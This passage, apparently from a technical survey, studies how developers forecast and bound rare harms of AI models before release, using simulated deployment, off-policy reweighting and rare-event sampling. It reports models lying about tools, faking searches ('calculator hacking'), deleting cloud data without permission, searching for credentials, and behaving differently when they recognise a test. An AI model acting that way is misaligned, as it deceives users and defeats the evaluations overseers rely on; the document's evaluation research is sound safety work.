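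Deployment simulation uses the candidate's own responses, but the old assistant helped produce the conversations that precede them. The forecast therefore depends on a coverage assumption about situations rather than actions. It is right only if the candidate's own conversations would have the same distribution of prefixes as the log, or if any differences don't affect the harm rate.

Treat each prefix as a context x. Let D_μ(x) be its frequency in the log, D_π(x) its frequency once the candidate is deployed, and g(x) the probability that the candidate's next response does harm. The forecast F and the true rate R are

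$$F=\sum_x D_\mu(x)\,g(x),\qquad R=\sum_x D_\pi(x)\,g(x).$$

Their difference is the sum of (D_π − D_μ)g. Since g lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when g is 1 for every prefix that becomes more common under the candidate, and 0 for every other prefix. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which gives an additive limit on the error:

$$|R-F|\le \mathrm{TV}(D_\pi,D_\mu)=\tfrac12\sum_x|D_\pi(x)-D_\mu(x)|.$$

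If no prefix is more than C times as common under the candidate as in the log, replacing D_π(x) with C·D_μ(x) gives a multiplicative limit:

$$R\le C\,F.$$

The additive limit is almost useless for rare harms. With a distance of 0.05 and a forecast of 10⁻⁵, the true rate could be from zero to just over 5%, about 5,000 times the forecast. A candidate could reach that upper limit if 5% of its prefixes were of a kind absent from the log and it always responded to them harmfully. Guaranteeing that the true rate is at most double the forecast would require a distance of 10⁻⁵ or less.

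If the largest ratio is 2, by contrast, the true rate could be at most 2 in 100,000. The two distributions could still be up to 0.5 apart in total variation, because the multiplicative limit allows large changes in common situations as long as none becomes more than twice as common. The largest ratio is also 2 in the payment-screen example, where the candidate opens the screen in 80% of conversations and the old assistant in 40%. Regenerating the responses on that screen would therefore forecast 4 wrong payments per 10,000 conversations instead of 8. Doubling the forecast gives the correct rate, while the additive limit allows any rate up to 40%.

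However, the developer can't calculate the largest ratio from the log, for the same reason that coverage over many steps is hard to measure. This ratio is infinite for the candidate described earlier that asks whether to send the money to another account.

The assumption is safest for the first response in a conversation. Customers write their first message before the assistant responds, so those prefixes change only if the customers or their requests change. A developer could report harm rates separately for first and later responses and trust the forecasts for first responses more.

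Later prefixes also contain the old assistant's replies, which the candidate may imitate. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of tool use in conversation, supplies correct earlier turns as context and warns that they can artificially raise a model's scores on later turns. Similarly, a careful old assistant's replies could make a careless candidate look safer. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found signs that comparisons of social bias between models can depend on whether the user's messages are fixed in advance or respond to the model's latest reply.

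The problem should grow with the number of steps, since Gonuguntla found that swapped agents quickly diverged from logged runs. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts for ChatGPT.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving disallowed content, such as harassment, and others involving misaligned actions, such as lying about tools. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not apply to those groups.

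The forecasts were compared with two baselines. The challenging-prompts baseline uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and covers only disallowed content. The previous-rate baseline uses each category's rate under the preceding model as the forecast for the next one.

The simulation did well at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, it was right 84% of the time.

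The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. The challenging prompts produced no extremist responses from any of the models, so all three comparisons were ties, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong predictions. The simulation got all three right, but the rates it forecast were very low. One forecast rise, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, amounts to one extra response in 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

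Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

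The formal comparison for GPT-5.4 gave no support for the claim that simulation beats the previous-rate baseline overall (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score wasn't better. The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases, which gives common misbehaviours more influence. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

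| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which the previous-rate baseline could not do because it assumes no change. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average than the baseline. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers don't know beforehand which categories will change most, so they can't limit the simulation to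 those.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted a sixfold fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. In the published figures, all nine GPT-5.4 forecasts that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

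The audit step did better on the same behaviour, calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated responses would have caught it before that release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in this traffic, so the audit's sensitivity has been tested on just one fairly common behaviour.

#### Predictions made after release

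The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis were finished after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered an initial set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the baselines that had both favoured their own method.

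| Forecasts | p against previous rates | p against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues say that even the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory. The updated pipeline may be better, but showing that would require forecasts for a later model from a pipeline fixed before that model's release.

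### Where the errors came from

Forecasts can fail because the prefixes are wrong or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then had it regenerate responses to its own prefixes. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of the prefixes, they compared these simulated responses with the ones GPT-5.4 gave to GPT-5.2's prefixes.

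The errors multiply:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{\text{rate on old prefixes}}{\text{rate on own prefixes}}\times\frac{\text{rate on own prefixes}}{\text{real rate}}.$$

The prefix error is the first fraction on the right, and the environment error is the second. The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are large.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for an error of at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

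This is encouraging because better engineering can improve the environment, but it can't show how users would respond to a new model. However, the figure of 2.5 comes from one pair of similar models and 20 fairly common behaviours. It averages over all the prefixes that lead to a behaviour, so it does not limit the largest ratio, and a rarer harm could depend on situations that changed much more. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

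Prefixes can also go out of date while the same model is in use. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

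### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when an agent uses tools. If a regenerated response from the shop's assistant calls the refund tool, the tool must not send any money, but it must return a believable reply so the assistant can continue. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have changed since the conversation was logged.

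Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. They tested this simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code that needed no outside access.

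To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the full simulation, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

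The win rate is an average over ordinary tasks, so it could stay near 50% even if the simulator handled a few unusual situations badly. The original run is also less helpful when the candidate takes a different path, which is where a new harm is most likely to appear. For example, if a simulated refund tool always reported success, the test would not show what the candidate does when a payment fails.

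### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Regenerated conversations reduce this risk because their prefixes come from real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from standard test suites as tests.

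Under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes models suspicious in simulation, and whether those situations overlap with the ones that matter for safety. Someone replied that the triggers include tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has been edited since the model last read it, and that these also occur in real use. The situations probably do overlap somewhat, since Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulation could therefore be least reliable in some of the situations where harm is most likely.

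More recent results show less similarity between simulation and real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and Sol received 73. If the flags were independent and both models had the same underlying rate, a split that uneven would occur about once in 4,000 comparisons. But in 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

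OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained the improvement. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also argues that the 0.76% is a poor comparison because several models produced the original traffic. It puts more weight on the realism test, in which the judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time.

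*gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post about the release, objects that the judge in that test was Sol. If Astra is better than Sol at spotting a simulation, Sol's difficulty in doing so is weak evidence about what Astra noticed. The post suggests having Sol repeat its own earlier tasks in simulation with Astra as the judge, which would test the objection directly. It adds that Astra may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The check on tasks where Astra stated no suspicion can't rule this out, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

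The post also disputes the conclusion that Astra is "better aligned", because the flags came from everyday tasks. In an exchange it quotes, an OpenAI employee agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra was in some real sense more aligned than Sol. The simulation supports the narrower claim that Astra would receive fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks like these. Even on those tasks, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

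### A public substitute for the log

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. They regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right in 50%.

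*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

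The largest errors came from poor coverage. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and the conversations contain little of the tool use that is now common. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. An outside evaluator of the shop's assistant would have the same problem, because old chats contain few situations where an assistant could issue a refund.

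Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some graders use to judge intent. Hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public prefixes also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those 11, the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Behaviour in ordinary chats might therefore predict behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults such as hallucination may largely determine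 Petri's overall scores too, and they don't know which explanation is correct.

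## Can coverage certify that a rare harm is rare?

A developer can use regenerated responses to forecast a candidate assistant's harm rate. Before releasing the assistant, the developer may want a stronger result called a certificate, which is an upper limit on the harm rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Certificates matter most for harms that are too rare to estimate.

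Now suppose the harm is that the shop's assistant reveals one customer's home address to another. This happens in none of the million logged conversations. The developer wants to conclude that a candidate with good coverage is also safe.

### The argument for a certificate

Steier calls off-policy evaluation a "natural deployment gate" and describes how a developer could use it. At each step of an episode, a classifier learns to distinguish logged behaviour from simulated runs of the candidate. The developer uses its outputs to estimate importance weights and clips them at a maximum. The candidate passes if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and few logged data points are isolated from the rest. The developer then calculates an interval for the candidate's value and releases it if the interval is narrow and favourable.

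Steier presents these thresholds as practical defaults and lists coverage estimates with proven error rates as an open problem. A more rigorous argument replaces the thresholds with five premises:

- The log could contain every harm that the candidate can cause.
- The largest ratio between the candidate's behaviour and the log is bounded and known.
- Every logged harm has the right label.
- Users and tools will respond to the candidate as they did to the old assistant.
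- The log is large enough.

If all five hold, the developer can derive a limit in two steps. The first step concerns only the old assistant. If its harm rate is x, the chance that n independent conversations all pass without harm is (1 − x)ⁿ. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the same formula for software that has passed every test. Setting this chance to 5% gives x ≈ 3/n. After a million harmless conversations, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the old assistant's harm rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

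The second step transfers this limit to the candidate. No weight exceeds the largest ratio, so

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_\mu[w\,r]\;\le\;w_{\max}\,\mathbb E_\mu[r]\;=\;w_{\max}\,V(\mu).$$

If the largest ratio is 50, the candidate can do any harmful thing at most 50 times as often as the old assistant did, so its harm rate is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

If the developer knows only the second moment of the weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a much weaker limit:

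$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]\;V(\mu)}.$$

A second moment of 50 guarantees only that the harm rate is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻², or 80 times the previous figure. Both limits follow from standard inequalities, not from experiments.

An example shows that the weaker limit isn't just the result of a loose calculation. Suppose the old assistant takes a disastrous action three times in a million conversations, and a candidate takes it in 1.2% of them. The ratio for that action is about 4,000, but the second moment is only about 50, so the log's effective sample size is about 20,000. A developer who treated this as 20,000 live conversations without harm would calculate a limit of 3/20,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The candidate's true harm rate of 1.2% is 80 times higher.

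The derivation is convenient when there are many candidates because its 95% confidence applies to a single statement, that the old assistant's harm rate is below 3 in a million. If that statement is true, the limits for all twenty candidates hold at once, so the developer doesn't need the union bound. The limits also hold for candidates written after studying the log. This works only if the developer knows the ratios, because estimating them would introduce a separate chance of error for each candidate.

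### Harms that the log could not contain

If a log contains no harms, the importance-weighted estimate of the harm rate is zero for every candidate, even a candidate that would reveal an address in every conversation. A doubly robust estimate is also zero if its outcome model was trained only on the harm scores in that log. The estimated standard error is zero in both cases. The developer can't use these estimates to rank the candidates, let alone show that any of them is safe.

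Coverage diagnostics can look excellent even when a candidate causes a harm that never appears in the log. Suppose a candidate behaves exactly like the old assistant, except that in one conversation in 1,000 it forwards the customer's order history, including the home address, to the wrong person. The old assistant never did this. Every logged conversation has a weight of 0.999, so the effective sample size is the full million and the 99th percentile is 0.999. The remaining check in Steier's gate uses only logged data points, so it gives the same result for every candidate. The candidate passes all three checks with an estimated harm rate of zero, although its true harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The only hint of the missing coverage would be a mean weight of 0.999 instead of 1, which the gate doesn't check.

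Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into two parts. The log identifies the part that comes from actions the logging policy might have taken. It doesn't identify the part that comes from actions the logging policy would never take. If the only thing known about the second part is that scores lie between 0 and 1, then

$$V_{\text{covered}}(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\text{covered}}(\pi)+u,$$

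where u is the share of the candidate's behaviour that the log could not contain. No valid upper limit can be lower than u without further assumptions. For the candidate that forwards order histories, the limit can't fall below 1 in 1,000, however long the log is.

A better estimator can't remove this floor. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) constructs two environments that produce identical logs because the logging policy never takes one of two actions. A candidate that takes the missing action gets the worst possible result in one environment and the best in the other. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer in both, so it can't validly guarantee anything better than the worst result.

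Clipping or discarding extreme weights doesn't help either. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such remedies typically change the population that the estimate describes, or avoid claims about the part that lacks support in the log. That part may matter most to a developer worried about new harms.

Khan and colleagues show how an extra assumption can lower the limit. Suppose the old assistant never refunded claims above $100, and a candidate refunds claims of up to $150. If the harm rate at $100 is 0.1%, and the developer assumes that it changes by at most 0.01 percentage points per dollar, the rate at $150 is at most 0.6%. The developer can vary the assumed rate of change to see how much the conclusion depends on it, but the log can't confirm the assumption for refunds above $100. A similar assumption would be hard to defend for text, where changing one digit can send an order history to the wrong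 address.

New models produce new kinds of misbehaviour, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. If GPT-5 never did this, reweighting GPT-5's conversations could not have revealed it.

### Knowing the largest ratio

Shared support removes the floor, but the developer still needs to know the largest ratio. The largest weight in the log doesn't provide this value, because the highest ratios occur for behaviour that the old assistant rarely or never showed.

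For long episodes, the developer could calculate an upper limit on the whole-episode ratio by multiplying the largest one-step ratios, as Jiang and Xie do. To keep the product below 50 over 20 decisions, no one-step ratio can exceed 1.22. If the assistant writes ten replies of 200 tokens each, the limit per token is 1.002, so no token's probability could rise by more than 0.2% in any context. Ordinary fine-tuning would almost certainly exceed that. The largest ratio for a whole conversation might be smaller than this product, but someone would have to prove that.

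The developer can do better with single replies by accepting a small exception. Let u_C be the share of the candidate's behaviour whose ratio exceeds some chosen C, including anything the log could not contain. Treating all of that share as harmful gives

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;C\,V(\mu)+u_C .$$

For the first reply in a conversation, the developer can estimate u_C by having the candidate answer a million logged opening messages and calculating each reply's probability under both models. If no ratio exceeds 50, then u₅₀ is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, which adds only 2% to the earlier limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. These checks do need a union bound, because each candidate has its own sample. For twenty candidates, that roughly doubles the number of samples each one needs.

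A real language model probably wouldn't pass this check, because ratios multiply so quickly within a reply. The check also covers only harms in the first reply, because the log doesn't show how customers would respond to the candidate.

### Recognising a harm

The derivation treats a conversation without a harm label as harmless. If the grader catches only a share s of the old assistant's harms, the upper limit on the true harm rate after a million conversations without a harm label is 3/(s × 10⁶). At s = 0.5, the candidate's limit doubles to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The developer can't measure s from a log with no detected harms, so they would have to insert known examples of harm to test the grader. If the grader misses one kind of harm completely, the log provides no limit on the rate of that kind.

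StepCOPS shows how a rigorous guarantee can apply to the wrong quantity. It certifies many language-model configurations at once, but it has each one answer the test prompts instead of reweighting a log. A jury of five models scores the answers. StepCOPS uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum score for each configuration, then 2,500 fresh prompts to test whether fewer than 10% of answers fall below it. Over 500 trials with 24 configurations, the guarantee held for the selected configuration 96.4% of the time, compared with a target of 95%.

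Shihab and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the jury's score, not human safety, so a harmful answer that the jury scores highly counts as good. The 10% level is also far from rare. Even if no answer fell below the minimum, 2,500 prompts and 24 configurations could initially support a claim about, at best, the worst 0.25% of answers, or about 1 in 400.

Harms that nobody has thought of are even harder to certify as rare. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new type of misalignment more common than 2.86 per 100,000 responses. An audit of about 700,000 responses found none. Their threshold assumes that the audit would detect any new type that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new types. If detecting a new type took 100 appearances, the same calculation would give about 18 per 100,000. The published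 threshold is nearly seven times 3/n, even though coverage was perfect because the responses came from GPT-5.4 itself.

### Users and tools that respond as before

Importance weights account for changes in the agent, but not for changes in its environment. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the two assumptions needed to assess a changed system from a log of the current one. Invariance means that everything the developer doesn't deliberately replace, including users and tools, behaves as it did before. No anticipation means that nothing responds to news that a change is coming.

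Under these assumptions, a sufficiently detailed log gives the harm rate directly for episodes in which the changed agent would act exactly as the old one did. For the other episodes, the evaluator must use similar logged cases, new runs from a saved state, or a worst-case limit. If a new version of the shop's assistant would act as logged throughout 70% of conversations, the worst case is that the other 30% all end in harm. A longer task gives the agent more chances to depart from the log, so the share of episodes in which it acts as logged throughout can only stay the same or fall.

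In the sandbox experiments of Zhao and colleagues, predictions failed when the agent's prompt announced a new approval rule. Customers could cause a similar problem. If word spreads that the new assistant gives out addresses when somebody claims to be a courier, people will try it. If such attempts came to occur in one conversation in 10,000 and always succeeded, they alone would add 10⁻⁴ to the harm rate, which is two-thirds of the limit derived above. The log and the agents' probabilities would stay the same.

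Research on autonomous vehicles deals with a similar problem when a car moves to a new operating area. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 scenarios without failure in the old area count for about as much as 120 in the new one. If the car has already completed 200 scenarios in the new area, adding the old ones raises confidence in its safety from 0.844 to about 0.899, and more scenarios from the old area add little. The figure of 120 depends on assumed prior probabilities, one of which reflects the new area having fewer adverse situations. Old evidence can therefore support a safety case, but how much it counts depends on a judgement about the new area.

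### How large the log must be

The 3/n limit applies to independent conversations. If the million conversations came in 10,000 groups of 100, and the conversations in each group always had the same outcome, the log would contain 10,000 independent tests. The old assistant's limit would rise from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the candidate's from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻². Real conversations are less closely related than this, but a software fault or a popular scam can affect many of them at once.

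Even with independent conversations, a log may be too small to contain the harm in question. If a candidate's harm rate is p and the largest ratio is C, the old assistant's rate could be as low as p/C. The log then needs about 3C/p episodes for a 95% chance of containing at least one harm:

| Candidate's harm rate | Live episodes of the candidate | Logged episodes, C = 5 | Logged episodes, C = 50 |
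|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 150 million | 1.5 billion |

The shop's million conversations are nearly enough for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. At C = 50, the log would have an 86% chance of containing at least one example of the harm. For a harm rate of 1 in a million, the chance would be only 2%.

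Regenerating responses lets the candidate produce its own behaviour, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If the simulated conversations are independent and representative, the chance of seeing it is about 10%. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but say even this wouldn't be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't elicit.

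A method can also meet its stated accuracy, ε, and still miss a rarer harm. If ε is 0.01 and the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, all the harm could occur in the rare situations that CAESAR, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, discards.

### The same evidence as a staged rollout

A developer can guarantee a largest ratio by including the candidate's own conversations in the log. Suppose a share α of the log comes from the candidate and the rest comes from the old assistant, written μ₀. Then

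$$\frac{\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\mu_0}\;\le\;\frac1\alpha .$$

This holds for any episode, even one that the old assistant could never have produced. If none of the n episodes contains a harm, the candidate's limit is

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac3n\;=\;\frac{3}{\alpha n}.$$

But αn is the number of episodes that the candidate handled itself, and counting only those episodes gives the same limit. With α = 2% of a million conversations, the largest ratio is at most 50 and the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the same limit as 20,000 harmless live conversations would give. Companies already collect this kind of evidence in staged rollouts, where a small share of users gets the new version first.

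The old assistant's share of the log helps only if the developer has separate evidence that the old assistant's behaviour overlaps with the candidate's. If the ratio to the old assistant is known to be at most 50, the combined ratio falls to about 25, which halves the limit.

The same calculation explains a worked example in Steier's survey. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 30 steps, and the log has 5,000 episodes from a policy that moves at random. The trained candidate fails the coverage checks, with an effective sample size of 74 and a 99th-percentile weight of 115. The developer then runs the candidate for 200 more episodes, with some random exploration. The effective sample size rises to 312, the 99th-percentile weight falls to 21, and the candidate passes.

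If those 200 episodes had come from the candidate without added exploration, they would have made up 1/26 of the log. The largest ratio would have been at most 26, and the effective sample size about 200 or more. So practically any candidate would have met both thresholds with 200 live runs. If none of those runs contained a harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.5%.

Steier's example has a second gate, which limits how far the policy's value can fall short of the best possible. The candidate passes because the upper limit on its shortfall is 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.15, both measured as shares of the maximum score. That tolerance may be reasonable for a policy's average performance, but 15 percentage points is too wide to exclude a rare harm.

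### What weighted logs can do

Logs are more useful for rejecting candidates than for approving them. A lower limit on the harm rate doesn't require coverage, because behaviour missing from the log can only add harm. In the earlier example with 10,000 refund requests, B's estimated harm rate is 10.3%, with a margin of 6.1 percentage points when the developer compares twenty candidates. B's true rate is therefore at least about 4%, and a developer who tolerates 1% can reject B without exposing any customers to it. This works only if the log contains the harm, as it does in that example.

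Logs can also put an upper bound on how often a small update causes harm. Suppose the old assistant offers a refund in 10% of conversations and a candidate does so in 15%. If the same model writes the text for both, and each conversation contains only one such decision, everything else cancels and the candidate is at most 1.5 times as likely as the old assistant to produce any given conversation. If none of the million logged conversations revealed an address, the upper bound on the candidate's rate of revealing one is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Getting the same bound from a rollout would take about 670,000 live conversations.

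A developer can also force a larger update to stay within a known ratio. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe enough and a new policy optimised for performance. It caps how much more likely the agent can be than the safe policy to take any action, and enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposals. As the cap loosens, the agent goes from acting much like the safe policy to acting almost as the new policy would.

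In a simplified version with policy B, the old assistant refunds typed-in accounts 1% of the time and B refunds them 20% of the time. Capping every action at five times its old probability, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, reduces B's refund rate for these accounts to 5.9% and its harm rate from 10.3% to 3.3%. The old assistant's harm rate was 0.59%, so a tolerance of 1% would require a much tighter cap.

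Prinster and colleagues use the safe policy's data to choose the cap, moving from cautious to aggressive settings while the estimated risk stays within a tolerance the user sets. They guarantee that the average risk stays within that tolerance, assuming the environment doesn't change. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. The violations in these tasks, such as false medical claims, are presumably much more common than 1 in 10,000, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare harms.

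This approach removes the problem of an unknown ratio for single decisions, but it gives up some of the improvement. The ratios still multiply over several replies, so a cap of 1.5 on each reply allows a ratio of about 58 over ten replies. The developer would have to cap the ratio for the whole conversation or accept a much weaker limit.

### What a certificate should report

When the premises hold only partly, the developer can combine the earlier corrections into one limit:

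$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C\,U}{s}+u_C .$$

U is the upper limit on the rate of detected harms under the old assistant, s is the share of its harms that the grader catches, and u_C is the share of the candidate's behaviour whose ratio exceeds C. For example, if C = 50, U = 3 × 10⁻⁶, s = 0.8 and u_C = 0.001, the limit is about 1.2 × 10⁻³. More than four-fifths of that limit comes from u_C, so a larger log would barely lower it.

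For a sound certificate, the developer should report each of these numbers and the evidence for it. For C, they should specify whether they enforced the ratio, proved it or estimated it. For s, they should describe how they tested the grader on known harms. They should also report the number of independent episodes in the log and the definition of the harm, which they have to fix before looking at the log. When s and u_C are estimates, the stated confidence has to allow for errors in both, for every candidate.

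The certificate also needs the dates of the log and a list of what has changed since then, including tools, filters and the kinds of customers. The formula has no term for these changes, so a developer who expects them has to add a worst-case allowance or collect new data. For an assistant that writes free text over many turns, u_C is the hardest number to supply. If the developer can't limit it, the log supports no upper limit below 1.

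## Estimating rare harms by sampling from less safe versions of the candidate

A log with no examples of a harm can provide at most an upper limit on the harm's rate, and often not even that for an assistant that writes free text. A developer who can run the candidate may be able to estimate the rate by taking contexts from the log, drawing new responses from an altered version of the candidate that misbehaves more often, and reweighting those responses to reflect how likely the original candidate is to produce them.

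### Small weights instead of large ones

For a logged context x, let π̃ be the altered version, and let h be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The estimated probability of harm from N responses is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_j\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(a_j\mid x)}\,h(x,a_j),\qquad a_j\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

The estimate is the same weighted average as before, with the altered version in place of the logging policy. It doesn't use the old assistant's propensities, so the method works even if the shop never recorded them. The developer only needs the probability of each new response under the candidate and under the altered version. Averaging over a random sample of logged contexts gives a harm rate per response.

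Suppose that in one logged conversation, somebody claims to be a courier and asks for another customer's address. The candidate would reveal it once in 100,000 responses. In 2 responses per million it would quote the address, and in 8 per million it would forward the customer's order history. The old assistant did each of these a tenth as often. The table shows how many responses the developer would need for a standard error of 10% of the true rate:

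| Source of the responses | Harmful share | Weight of a harmful response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 100 million |
| Candidate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 million |
| Altered version, both harms more common | 20% | 0.00005 | 400 |
| Altered version, only quoting more common | 20% | 0.00001 or 1 | 8 million |

The old assistant's responses are a poor source for the estimate because few are harmful and each harmful one has a large weight. In the third row, harmful responses are common and all have the same small weight, so the estimate is 0.00005 times the fraction of responses that are harmful.

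Harmless responses score zero, so their weights don't affect the estimate. The altered version can therefore be a poor match for the candidate overall, as long as it covers the candidate's harmful responses well.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If p is the candidate's true probability of harm and r is the altered version's, then

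$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

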